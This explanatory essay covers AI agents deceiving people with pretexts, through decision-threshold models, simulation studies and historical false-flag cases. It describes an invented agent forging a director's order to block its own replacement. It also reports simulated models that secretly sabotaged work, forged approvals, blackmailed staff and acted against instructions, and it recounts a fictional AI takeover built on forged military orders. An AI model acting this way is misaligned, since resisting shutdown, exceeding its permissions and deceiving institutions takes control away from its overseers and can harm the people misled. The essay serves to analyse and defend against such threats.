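# How AI agents could use pretexts to make legitimate actors act for them

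## What a pretext is and why an AI agent might use one

In security, a pretext is a false account of the facts, or of who is asking, that a deceiver invents to get someone else to do what the deceiver wants. The person who acts on it usually has real authority to do something, such as arrest a suspect, open a door or release a payment, and believes the situation calls for it. Fraudsters, spies and hoax callers have long used pretexts. An AI agent, meaning an AI model that works through many steps on its own using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account, could use them too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) already listed deception and persuasion among the ways advanced AI might gain power at humanity's expense.

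Suppose a company has put an AI agent in charge of its maintenance calendar, and two technicians are in the server room replacing the machines the agent runs on. The agent aims to prevent the replacement. It cannot lock a door, but it can send email, so it poses as the company's facilities director and emails the firm that guards the building. It writes that the room must be empty by two o'clock, that the technicians' passes are no longer valid, and that nobody may enter until further notice. The guard firm's contract gives it the power to clear the room and keep people out, so two guards walk the technicians out and lock the door.

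The chain starts with an aim that the agent cannot reach with its own tools. The agent then makes a false claim, in this case about who gave the order, to a legitimate actor (a person or body with real authority or access that acts in good faith). The actor believes the claim and uses its authority to act on it, here by locking a door. The actor can break the chain by checking the claim before acting. If the guards' duty manager had rung the facilities director on the number in the contract, she would have told him that she had ordered nothing. Ringing a number given in the email would have proved nothing, because the agent could have supplied that number and answered the call in a synthetic voice. Confirming a request by a route that the requester did not supply is called an independent-channel check.

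Checking who sent the email might not have helped. Companies give agents access to mailboxes to make them useful, and this one might have written from the director's real account. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) distinguishes three checks: authentication establishes who sent a message, verification finds support for what it claims, and authorization determines whether anyone has permission for the act. The paper makes these distinctions for agents that mislead other agents, but they apply equally to the guards. The guards' situation resembles what computer scientists have called the confused deputy problem since 1988, in which an intermediary misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

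The wider term for such tricks is social engineering. Most of the definitions in *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, concern tricking people into revealing information such as a password, whereas the email to the guards is meant to make them act. Criminal law has long dealt with this kind of trick as innocent agency. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* illustrates it with an English case from 1840. A mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the child. The nurse never gave it, but her own five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the boy's act as the mother's. Williams (1992) explains in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator rather than an accessory, because the innocent agent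 has committed no crime.

But the doctrine requires someone with a guilty mind at the start of the chain. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent legally has no such mind, so if its user intended no crime either, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. Innocent agency also does not make an outsider guilty of certain Australian federal offences that only public officials can commit, even if the outsider uses an official as an instrument.

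### Why an agent might borrow authority

An agent without a body needs people for most physical tasks, and the simplest way to get their help is to pay them. Krook argues that fairly simple agents can already act in the physical world by hiring people through freelance platforms. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for agents to hire people, and found a median price of $25 per worker. But nobody on such a marketplace can legitimately sell an arrest, a court order or the second signature on a bank transfer. Institutions provide these to people who appear entitled to ask for them. People make many of these requests in writing or by phone, which an agent can also do.

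The agent also needs a reason not to ask honestly. In the 2025 tests in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models generally preferred ethical means and turned to harmful ones when the scenario ruled out the ethical ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with simulated workplaces. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected in vain to an experiment. It reasoned that the team would probably restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it sabotaged the run in secret. In another, the model deployed unauthorized security procedures and forged a colleague's name as the approver, which is very close to what the invented agent did to the guard company.

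These scenarios are weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers adjusted them until they found failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario that it might be in a test. But the scenarios do show that a current model can think of forging an approval without anyone suggesting it.

Unlike an honest request, a pretext puts a false statement on record, and one phone call may expose it. An agent that took this risk into account would presumably favour acts that are over quickly or hard to reverse.

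### Emergencies, orders and agreement

The agent could have told the guards that gas was leaking in the server room. That would have been a false emergency, a pretext claiming that harm is imminent so that the actor responds before checking. Many institutions act first in emergencies because, in a real gas leak, people may die while someone checks. Urgency also makes readers less likely to notice the deceptive parts of a message, according to research collected in *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022). In *Inside Deception*, Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 factors that deceivers exploit and judged that ten mainly trigger hasty action, six create a false belief and five hide the truth. This sorting was a workshop's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that a deceiver may gain as much from rushing people as from convincing them.

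The email in the director's name was a false authorization, which claims that someone entitled to give an order has given it. It exploits hierarchy, because guards check whether the right person wants a server room emptied rather than whether emptying it is wise. The deceiver therefore only has to fake that person's approval. Fraudsters often do the same in business email compromise, posing as a senior executive in a forged or hijacked business message so that staff pay the wrong account.

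False corroboration is agreement among sources that seem independent but come from one deceiver. It exploits the trust that people rightly place in agreement. If three independent sources each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand, but if one deceiver controls all three, it rises back to one in ten. An AI agent can write in several styles and produce several voices with little effort, so it could manufacture such agreement more easily than a human fraudster who needs accomplices.

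The three can work together. In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several familiar colleagues, and authorized transfers of about HK$200 million ($25 million). The others on the call were deepfakes. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) identifies authority, urgency, secrecy and staged agreement in the case. He adds that the live call itself discouraged checking, because breaking off to verify colleagues' identities would have looked unprofessional. This is a good observation, though his model is one practitioner's and he has so far applied it only to this case.

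### What falls outside the definition

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes accounts that treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A pretext is a form of trickery. If the agent had written to the facilities director under its own name and argued that the replacement should wait, it would have been persuading her, even if it argued badly. Pressure such as nagging or guilt trips may well be manipulative, but the target can see it happening, and it doesn't require a false account of anything.

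Selective truth is harder to classify because, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, selective disclosure can change someone's decision while every disclosed fact remains true. If an agent tells the guards that the server room alarm is sounding but omits that this is a scheduled test, the account as a whole is false, which makes it a pretext in a way that choosing one's best arguments is not. Experimenters sometimes define falsehood more narrowly. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of agents that try to win other agents' approval, does not count unverifiable assertions as false claims, so its rate of false claims understates how often the agents made things up. For a guard at a desk, an invented claim that can't be checked is worse than one that can.

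One of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues includes influence both with and without a pretext. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an office assistant, had good grounds to think that its company had published a misleading safety result. When the system blocked its attempts to reach outsiders, it gave a hesitant employee the evidence, told her which ways of reaching them remained and, at her request, helped her word a post. It had warned her about the risk to her job and did not lie to her about the facts, so it steered her without a pretext. The post, however, was disguised as an ordinary question about methods, and the outside researchers who replied did not know what they were taking part in.

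Payment differs from a pretext because the worker knows there is a bargain, even if they don't know its purpose. The two overlap when the job description is false or the worker is mistaken about who is hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 listings on RentAHuman had the poster labelled as human, including all 99 submitted through software channels. Workers there cannot reliably tell whether a person or a machine employs them.

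When a model blackmails an employee with the threat of exposure, as happened in Anthropic's simulations, the employee can tell from the first message that something is wrong and may report it, whereas the guards see an ordinary instruction.

An agent may also tell the truth without permission. In another of the 2026 simulations, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a startup founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was giving his investors a final figure that hid the payment. In one run, the model told the lawyer handling the startup's closure, then warned investors not to rely on the figure even though the founder had told it to stop. This was an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the scope set by the agent's operators, and it could have done serious harm if the model had misread the accounts. But the warning was true, and an investor who called the lawyer to check would have found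 support for it, so the check that stops a pretext would not have stopped this warning.

A model that misreads a calendar and tells the guards to clear the wrong room has made an honest mistake and deceived nobody, although the guards receive much the same email as they would in a deception. The difference is whether the model knew its claim was false. To judge that, Lynch and colleagues look at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat the written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect what drives the model. Published definitions treat intent differently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception as requiring an attempt to mislead, whereas *AI Deception* (2025) describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit them. The second definition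 is easier to apply to a machine, because an observer can look for the benefit without settling what the machine intended, but it risks including errors that happen to benefit the system. Some reports from real use cannot be clearly classified as deception or error. For example, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the chatbot Grok invented review queues and ticket numbers for months.

### Whose deception it is

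People ran the Hong Kong fraud and used AI as a tool. An agent that deceives on its own initiative is a different threat, because there may be no human criminal to deter and no instruction to find. Krook describes an intermediate case, in which a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it.

There is much stronger evidence of people using agents for abuse than of agents acting on their own aims or being hijacked by outsiders. Mehta and Deshkumar observed people using RentAHuman's software channels to automate abuse such as credential fraud. They found only suggestive traces of agents pursuing aims that their users had not approved, and could not rule out a person behind the account. They saw no case of an agent hijacked by an outsider's hidden instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* is sceptical of much research on scheming AI, but accepts that there is good evidence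 that models will deceive when instructed to, and some evidence that they do so unprompted. Its example is a simulated stock trader that acted on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager.

Most of what is known about pretexts comes from people deceiving people, often without any AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, lists pretexting as the attackers' way in for 6% and phishing for 16%. It also notes that attackers now use generative AI at several stages of their work. These figures don't measure how often an AI agent would try a pretext unprompted. They are more useful to the people who receive pretexts, because the same defence can work against a human or an agent. For example, calling the number in the contract lets the guards' duty manager check an emailed request equally well whether a thief or an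 agent wrote it.

We can compare cases as different as a hoax emergency call and a forged invoice by asking the same four questions about each. What did the deceiver forge? What did the legitimate actor check? How soon did somebody find out that the claim was false? What had the actor already done by then? The last two questions should be answered together, because discovery within ten minutes is soon enough to stop a bank transfer that takes a day to clear, but too late to stop a police raid that takes five minutes. For the guard company, the answers might be that the deceiver forged an order in the director's name, the company checked nothing, somebody discovered the deception after about three hours, and by then the guards had removed two technicians from the server room.

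## Why institutions act before they verify

The guard company in the invented example acted without checking anything, but a company that verified every report first would respond too slowly to emergencies such as fires. Police forces, hospitals and banks also receive claims that they must respond to before they can verify them. They need a rough idea of how confident to be before acting, which a short calculation can provide.

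### The action threshold

Suppose an institution thinks that a claim is true with probability p. Acting on the claim if it is false costs C, and ignoring it if it is true costs L. An institution that acts therefore expects to lose (1 − p)C, and one that ignores the claim expects to lose pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + L)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If ignoring a real gas leak is 19 times as bad as clearing a building for an invented one, C:L is 1:19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The building's managers should then clear it even if they think the report is probably false, and many of their evacuations will be unnecessary. A deceiver therefore doesn't need them to believe the story, only to think it has more than a 5% chance of being true.

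Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out the same rule in the 1970s for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With C in place of H and L in place of B, this is the same fraction. The paper also reports that doctors' actual thresholds are often very different, possibly because people don't weigh expected losses in this way. The formula gives a careful institution a standard to decide by, but it doesn't describe how a dispatcher actually thinks.

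The classic model also treats the probability and the stakes as independent, as Djulbegovic and colleagues point out. A deceiver can break this assumption, because whoever invents a claim also chooses how terrible it is. If the caller describes a leak that would kill ten times as many people, L rises from 19 to 190 and the threshold drops to about 0.5%. A careful recipient would have to lower p as well, because liars have a reason to tell the most alarming stories. But few people want to judge, while a caller is screaming at them, how far to lower it.

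The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. A guard company might care a lot about disobeying a client and little about two technicians who work for someone else. If the company counts only a tenth of C, its threshold falls from 5% to about 0.5%, although the harm to the technicians is unchanged.

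### What agreement is worth

Suppose one in 1,000 claims of a certain kind is true, and a report is ten times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten. The odds start at 1:999 and rise to 10:999 (a probability of about 1%) after one report, 100:999 (about 9%) after two, and 1,000:999 (about 50%) after three. An institution that acts once the probability reaches 5% would act after the second report.

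If one author wrote all three reports, they count as only one report, and the probability stays at about 1%. Even 1% is too high if that author would have sent the reports whether or not the claim was true. In that case the reports provide no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.1%.

The recipient usually doesn't know how many authors there are, and even a small chance that one person wrote every report makes matching reports much weaker evidence. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of arriving if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. Suppose also that, before any reports arrive, the recipient thinks there is a one in 100 chance that a single author will be behind all of them. Three matching reports then raise the probability that the claim is true to only about 2%, instead of the 50% they would justify if the authors were known to be separate. Three separate people would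 all make the same false report only one time in a million, but one person who makes a false report can easily make it three times. AI agents give recipients more reason to suspect a single author, because an agent can send several reports without accomplices. A fourth report would add little, so it would be more useful to check something the deceiver is unlikely to control, such as the institution's own camera.

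### When to check first

So far the institution has had to act or do nothing, but often it can also check the claim first. Let a check take t minutes, let r be the loss from each minute of delay if the claim is true, and let d be the share of false claims that the check catches. Assume that the check uses no resources other than time and never rejects a true claim.

An institution that acts at once expects to lose (1 − p)C, as before. One that checks first loses r·t if the claim is true, because it acts late. If the claim is false, it still loses C whenever the check misses the lie, which happens with probability 1 − d. Its expected loss is p·r·t + (1 − p)(1 − d)C. Subtracting one from the other, checking first beats acting at once when:

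p·r·t < (1 − p)·d·C

The left side is the harm that the delay causes honest people, and the right side is the harm from liars that the check prevents. The figures in the table are illustrative. One unit in the right-hand column is the expected harm of sending armed police to a home where nothing has happened.

| | Transfer to a new account | Reported shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true (p) | 99% | 50% |
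| Cost of acting on a false claim (C) | $500,000 | 1 unit |
| Loss per minute of delay if true (r) | $10 | 5 units |
| Length of the check (t) | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of false claims caught (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Expected cost of the delay (p·r·t) | $99 | 12.5 units |
| Expected saving from the check ((1 − p)·d·C) | $4,500 | 0.45 units |
| Longest check worth making | about 7.5 hours | about 11 seconds |

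The bank should check a request that is almost certainly genuine, while the police should go to a call that is as likely as not to be a hoax. A fraudster who wants the bank to pay before it checks has to convince it that waiting would lose a lot of money. With these figures, an employee who believes that a ten-minute wait would forfeit a deal worth more than about $4,500 will find it better to pay at once. But the deadline comes from the same person as the request, so an unusual deadline should lower p as well as raise r, just as a report of an unusually terrible gas leak should.

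An institution can respond quickly without committing itself to drastic action if it can split its response into a minor first step and a drastic second one. Police officers, for example, can drive towards a house while a call-taker keeps checking the report. The check doesn't delay them, and they may know more by the time they have to decide whether to break down the door.

Checking makes sense only within a range of probabilities. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, sets out two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In the gas leak example, C = 1 and L = 19. If the managers can run a check that catches 90% of false reports, but the delay adds a loss of 1 when the leak is real, the thresholds are about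 0.6% and 47%. With three independent reports, the probability of a leak is 50%, so the managers should clear the building immediately. With three reports known to come from one author, it is 1%, so they should check, whereas they would have ignored the reports if no check were available.

A check is a waste of time if its result can't change the decision. In an example from a National Academies text, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at either probability has no reason to order the test. Calling a number that the deceiver supplied is worse, because d is zero and the delay brings no benefit. It may also leave the caller more confident than before.

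### The catastrophic-risk argument

Deceiving an army could do far more harm than deceiving a guard company, because an army can start a war. Some writers on catastrophic risk think an AI with no body could still do enormous damage because people would act on its behalf. One possible motive is to avoid being switched off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans worry that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

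The most detailed version of this argument is a short story, Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. In it, an AI called U3 escapes its developer's control and sets up biotech companies with real boards and employees. The laboratory staff believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are building a weapon. U3 expects the surviving armed forces to fight back once it uses the weapon, so it first gets the United States and China to use up their missiles on each other.

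The deception begins when an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound receives a message saying that a senior party member needs a memo on the invasion of Taiwan planned for three months later. The assistant writes the memo and leaves it in an office, where a CIA informant collects it. U3 adds more evidence through hacked messaging apps and blackmailed officials until the CIA is confident that the plan is real. Meanwhile, China's leaders hear that the Americans are planning a strike, and believe it partly because they can see American forces building up in the Pacific. Finally, U3 calls a US naval ship in a commander's voice and orders an attack. The officer checks the authentication codes, finds that they match and approves the strike.

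Each stage fits one of the calculations above. The CIA thinks it has several sources when it has only one. The American build-up is harder to guard against because the evidence is real and the observers are honest, even though a lie may have helped cause the build-up. The officer checks the order but doesn't detect the forgery, because U3 has the codes. The strike surprises the president too, but he decides not to admit a mistake, and Congress authorizes force. By then, exposing the forged order might not stop the war.

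Clymer, an AI safety researcher, warns that his guesses are "probably wildly off", and July 2026, when the war in his story begins, has passed without a war. A story can show that the steps fit together but not how likely they are, and the author decides which officials get suspicious and when. Even so, some officials in his story do get suspicious, and the nuclear exchange U3 hoped for looks increasingly unlikely.

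### Catalytic war

Long before language models existed, strategists called this kind of plot a catalytic war, in which a third party starts a war between two others and, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction, comes out unharmed. Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* appeared in 1962, when the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none did. Governments have staged border incidents to justify wars of their own, but a catalytic war requires fooling both sides, or fooling one badly enough that the other must respond.

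Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, but argues that digital technology is making it more plausible, even for a group with no nuclear weapons. A shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, sketches several ways a third party might provoke such a war. The third party could attack the computer systems of two rivals so that each blames the other, flood social media with fake satellite images of one state's missile launchers on the move, or leak into one side's intelligence systems a deepfake of the other side's generals planning a first strike.

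Johnson gives a real example from 2016, when a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The report was false, and Israel's defence ministry denied it. The episode shows that an invented story can draw a nuclear warning from a serving minister. But a tweet takes almost no effort and is easy to retract, so the threshold for sending one is very low. The threshold for launching a missile should be many times higher, and Johnson notes that the accused state might use diplomatic back channels to show that a story is false.

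A crisis weakens that protection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the analyst Herb Lin, who warns of AI "amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, compressing decision timelines". Overloaded analysts take longer over each check, and shorter timelines leave less time for checking, which favours acting first. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* adds that misleading truths and distractions, as well as outright falsehoods, can raise nuclear risk. Fighting also helps a third party hide its role. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes one that hacks an autonomous weapon during a limited war and redirects it to targets that both sides had so far avoided. The state under attack would have little reason to suspect an outsider.

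A leader who keeps control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons can still make it on the basis of a lie. The catalytic scenarios depend on this kind of deception, so the common reassurance that no leader would let an AI decide on a launch doesn't address them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a good case for that reassurance, arguing that voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed handing over the decision and that authoritarian leaders dislike handing big decisions to anybody. In China, launch authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, and one of the three risks it drew from their answers was that AI would expose nuclear forces to new attacks, particularly through the people responsible for their security.

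Johnson's third parties are also people or states that use AI as a tool. The theory is harder to apply if an AI takes their place, because the catalyst is supposed to come out unharmed. A system that runs in data centres and needs electricity, spare parts and technicians has a lot to lose in a nuclear war. Unless it could do without these, it would have more reason to provoke a smaller conflict, or none at all.

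### Would it work?

A Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions the book leaves open, one of which is whether a misaligned AI would succeed. The doubts about pretexts are fairly specific, and some are stronger than others.

A large plot has to fool many people, any of whom may become suspicious. If each person has a 2% chance of seeing through the deception and raising the alarm, a plot that depends on 50 people has about a 36% chance of going unnoticed, and one that depends on 200 has less than a 2% chance. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that his team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and then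 survive without humans. He considers this "immensely challenging", though not impossible.

One good reply is that many of the people involved need to be told only a small lie. The laboratory workers in Clymer's scenario do real laboratory work and are wrong only about its purpose, so their chance of noticing the deception may be far below 2%. A provocation can also recruit people whom the deceiver never contacts. U3 deceives one naval officer, and thousands of sailors then fight on the orders of a real president. Another good reply is that Vermeer's conclusion covers only extinction. His team set aside global catastrophes short of extinction and judged that even firing every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, so an AI could fail all his tests for extinction and still start a terrible war.

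The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could have a tiny group of people build weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason". That is a pretext, but the reply assumes that the AI is already in control, so it doesn't address the harder question of how an AI without power would get people to give it any.

Long operations also leave traces. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 signs of an AI operating outside human control that investigators could look for, including unexpected network connections, odd procurement records and work far more thorough than a task requires. They think the most reliable place to look is currently the traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. These methods could catch an AI that spends months planting evidence or running shell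 companies. But they acknowledge that public information alone can't detect a loss of control in real time, and that outsiders can see much less of agents that run on local machines. Nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed case, because there hasn't been one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time.

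The traces left by a single forged order may be useful mainly in the inquiry afterwards. Even identifying the culprit correctly doesn't guarantee peace. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a robotics company secretly attacks its own government's computers, partly to increase support for attacking a foreign adversary. The government traces the attack to the company and sends in the military. This alarms robotics companies elsewhere, and many of them end up fighting their own governments.

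Institutions can also learn. Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that the best backstops against deepfakes are institutional rather than digital. A bank that requires call-backs or dual approval doesn't need to recognize a synthetic voice, as long as it follows the rule even when the caller asks it not to. A repeated trick will therefore work less and less well, at least where victims share what happened to them.

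Where checks are slow, however, learning to distrust reports can lead an institution to ignore real emergencies. Suppose an emergency service receives 50 genuine reports for every 50 false ones, and agents then multiply the false ones by 20. The chance that a given report is genuine falls from 50% to just under 5%. If the service acts only on reports with at least a 5% chance of being genuine, and has no quick way to check them, it would now be right to ignore them all, including the 50 real emergencies. Institutions also learn at different rates. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that war can wear down a government's ability to supervise and correct important decisions, and that the danger is greatest in fragile states with long conflicts. A provocateur who needs only one success would presumably try institutions in those states before a well-run bank.

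The last doubt is whether a very capable AI would bother with pretexts, and they do matter less to a system that can take what it wants directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deception as one of a range of capabilities that a loss of control would require, including an AI's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. An AI with all of them might break into the door's control system instead of writing to the guards. U3 has so many other powers that its lies to the CIA are little more than a precaution. Hacking can also support a lie, since a forged order is far more convincing when it comes from a hijacked account. Pretexts matter more to an agent with ordinary tools and a limited aim, which can write a good email but has no other way to get a door locked.

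## Provocateur operations and staged incidents

A provocateur operation is a staged or incited act that gives an army, a police force or a government a reason to use its power. Trial records, official inquiries and declassified papers describe several in detail, including whom the planners hoped to fool. People ran all of them, mostly before personal computers existed, so they are only indirect evidence about AI agents. But they are among the best-documented cases of false stories told to people who could respond with violence.

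### Mukden, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small explosive charge beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang) in Manchuria, north-eastern China. It did so little damage that a train passed soon afterwards. The officers behind the plot belonged to the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway, and wanted Japan to seize Manchuria. They blamed Chinese saboteurs, and by the next day their troops had occupied Mukden.

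The plotters steered their government mainly by starting fighting it could not easily stop, and less by deceiving it. The cabinet in Tokyo had not agreed to a conquest and tried to contain the fighting. But the Kwantung Army kept advancing, a general in Korea sent troops across the border without permission, and the cabinet then approved the money for them. Ministers had good reason to doubt the army's story, because Japan's consul general in Mukden had quickly reported that he suspected the army of planning the incident. By then, though, rejecting the story would have meant recalling troops who were already fighting, and the cabinet wasn't prepared to confront the army.

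They may have deceived people below them. The League of Nations sent a commission under the British diplomat Lord Lytton, which concluded that the Japanese operations "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence", according to a 1932 newspaper summary held by the National Library of New Zealand. But the commission did not rule out that the officers on the spot believed they were acting in self-defence. If they did, they were in the same position as the guards who walked the technicians out of the server room.

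Nish's *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932* recounts that the Chinese commander, Chang Hsueh-liang, was a guest at the British legation in Peking that evening. When he heard that the Japanese had taken Mukden and killed at least eighty Chinese soldiers, he immediately told his troops to put their weapons back in the depot and not to retaliate. Although his restraint gave the plotters no real Chinese attack to cite, they had already staged one.

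By the time Lytton's commission reached China in April 1932, the Japanese army had already set up a puppet state, Manchukuo, according to a Library of Congress summary. The commission reported that autumn, and the League refused to recognize Manchukuo, but Japan left the League and kept the territory until 1945. Testimony and memoirs revealed the details of the plot only after the war. The Library of Congress summary still attributes the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists", although it also calls the incident a pretext.

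### Gleiwitz and Mainila, 1939

Hitler had decided on war with Poland before his men staged any incidents at the border. In a speech to his commanders, he said he would provide a "propagandistic cause" for the war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not". The International Military Tribunal's *Blue Series*, Vol. 3 (1945), the published record of the main Nuremberg trial, quotes the speech. Harvard Law School's catalogue of the trial documents dates it to 22 August 1939, ten days before the invasion.

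In *Statement Alfred Naujocks*, an SS officer swore that Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Security Police, had ordered him around 10 August to fake a Polish attack on the radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border. On 31 August, Naujocks's men seized the station and broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish. The Gestapo murdered Franciszek Honiok, a farmer known for his Polish sympathies, and left his body there as evidence. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

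In an affidavit read to the International Military Tribunal on 20 December 1945, Naujocks recalled Heydrich telling him that "actual proof" of Polish attacks was needed for the foreign press and German propaganda. Foreign observers were sceptical from the start, and Germany let no neutral party investigate in detail. Two days after the invasion, Britain and France declared war on Germany. If Heydrich hoped the raid would keep them out of the war, it failed, but the invasion did not depend on its success.

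The Soviet Union used a similar method against Finland that November. Seven shells landed near the Soviet border village of Mainila, and the Soviet government accused Finland of firing them and causing casualties. Three Finnish observation posts had seen the shells land, about 800 metres inside Soviet territory. The Finnish commander, Mannerheim, had pulled his artillery back to prevent incidents like this, so none of his guns could have reached the village. Finland proposed a neutral investigation. The Soviet government refused, renounced its non-aggression pact with Finland and invaded four days after the shelling. Much later, the Russian historian Pavel Aptekar found no losses recorded in the daily reports of Soviet units in the area.

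The report of shelling at Mainila could have been checked almost at once, but nobody who could have stopped the invasion wanted the result. A government that wants a war loses nothing by going to war over a false report, and may even gain, so its action threshold is zero or below and it will act however unlikely the report is to be true.

Such a pretext gives the decision-maker an excuse but does not deceive them. One way to tell an excuse from a deception is to ask whether the actor would have done the same thing knowing the claim was false. Hitler plainly would have, but the officers on the spot at Mukden might not have, if they really believed someone had attacked them.

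An excuse can still deceive other people. It can persuade soldiers and taxpayers that a war is necessary, give friendly governments a justification to repeat, or satisfy a treaty that allows force only in self-defence. These effects make it easier for a government to do what it already wants, and may affect when it acts. But they are much weaker evidence that a deceiver can make an unwilling government fight.

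### The Lavon affair and Operation Northwoods

In 1954 Israeli military intelligence tried to influence Britain's decision on whether to withdraw its troops from Egypt's Suez Canal zone. Britain was negotiating the withdrawal, and Israel wanted the troops to stay. As Israel's Ministry of Defense recounts in *The Lavon affair*, military intelligence recruited a group of Egyptian Jews to plant bombs in cinemas, libraries and American educational centres, timed to explode hours after closing. The planners wanted the blame to fall on the Muslim Brotherhood, Egyptian communists or "local nationalists". Melman writes in *Are we any closer to solving the riddle of the Lavon Affair?* that the aim was to make President Nasser's government look unreliable to Washington and London. Like a catalytic war plot, the operation was meant to work through countries that didn't know who was behind it.

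About three weeks after the first bomb, another ignited early in the pocket of Philip Natanson, a member of the group, outside a cinema. A fire engine was already waiting there, possibly because the group's Israeli supervisor had informed on them. The police searched Natanson's flat and found evidence that led them to the others. Egypt hanged two of the group and imprisoned six. Britain agreed that October to withdraw its troops.

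*The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013) traces a chain of events from the plotters' trial to an Israeli raid on Gaza that killed 39 Egyptians, an Egyptian arms deal with the Soviet Union, the Suez crisis and French help with Israel's nuclear programme. Those events also had other causes, so this account may give the bombings too much weight. But exposing the plot clearly did not restore the earlier situation.

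It's still unclear who authorized the operation. The prime minister, Moshe Sharett, seems not to have known about it. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, said that the head of military intelligence, Binyamin Gibli, had acted without his approval, while Gibli said that Lavon had given him a spoken order. Melman describes a declassified transcript from December 1954 in which Gibli came close to conceding Lavon's account, though he later returned to his earlier story. Gibli's subordinates could do little to check a spoken order, and later inquiries were left with the two men's conflicting memories.

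The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), better known as Operation Northwoods, lists possible pretexts for an invasion. The suggestions include blowing up an American ship at Guantanamo Bay, faking a Cuban terror campaign in Florida, and holding mock funerals. The Joint Chiefs expected casualty lists in newspapers to cause "a helpful wave of national indignation".

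Their most elaborate idea used two matching aircraft. A copy of a registered civil aircraft would take off as a charter flight with passengers travelling under aliases, then drop to a low altitude and land at an air force base. The original, converted into a drone, would continue along the planned route, send a distress call over Cuba saying it was under attack by Cuban fighters, and explode on a radio signal. Radio stations would pick up the call and report it to the United States, so the government wouldn't have to "sell" the story itself.

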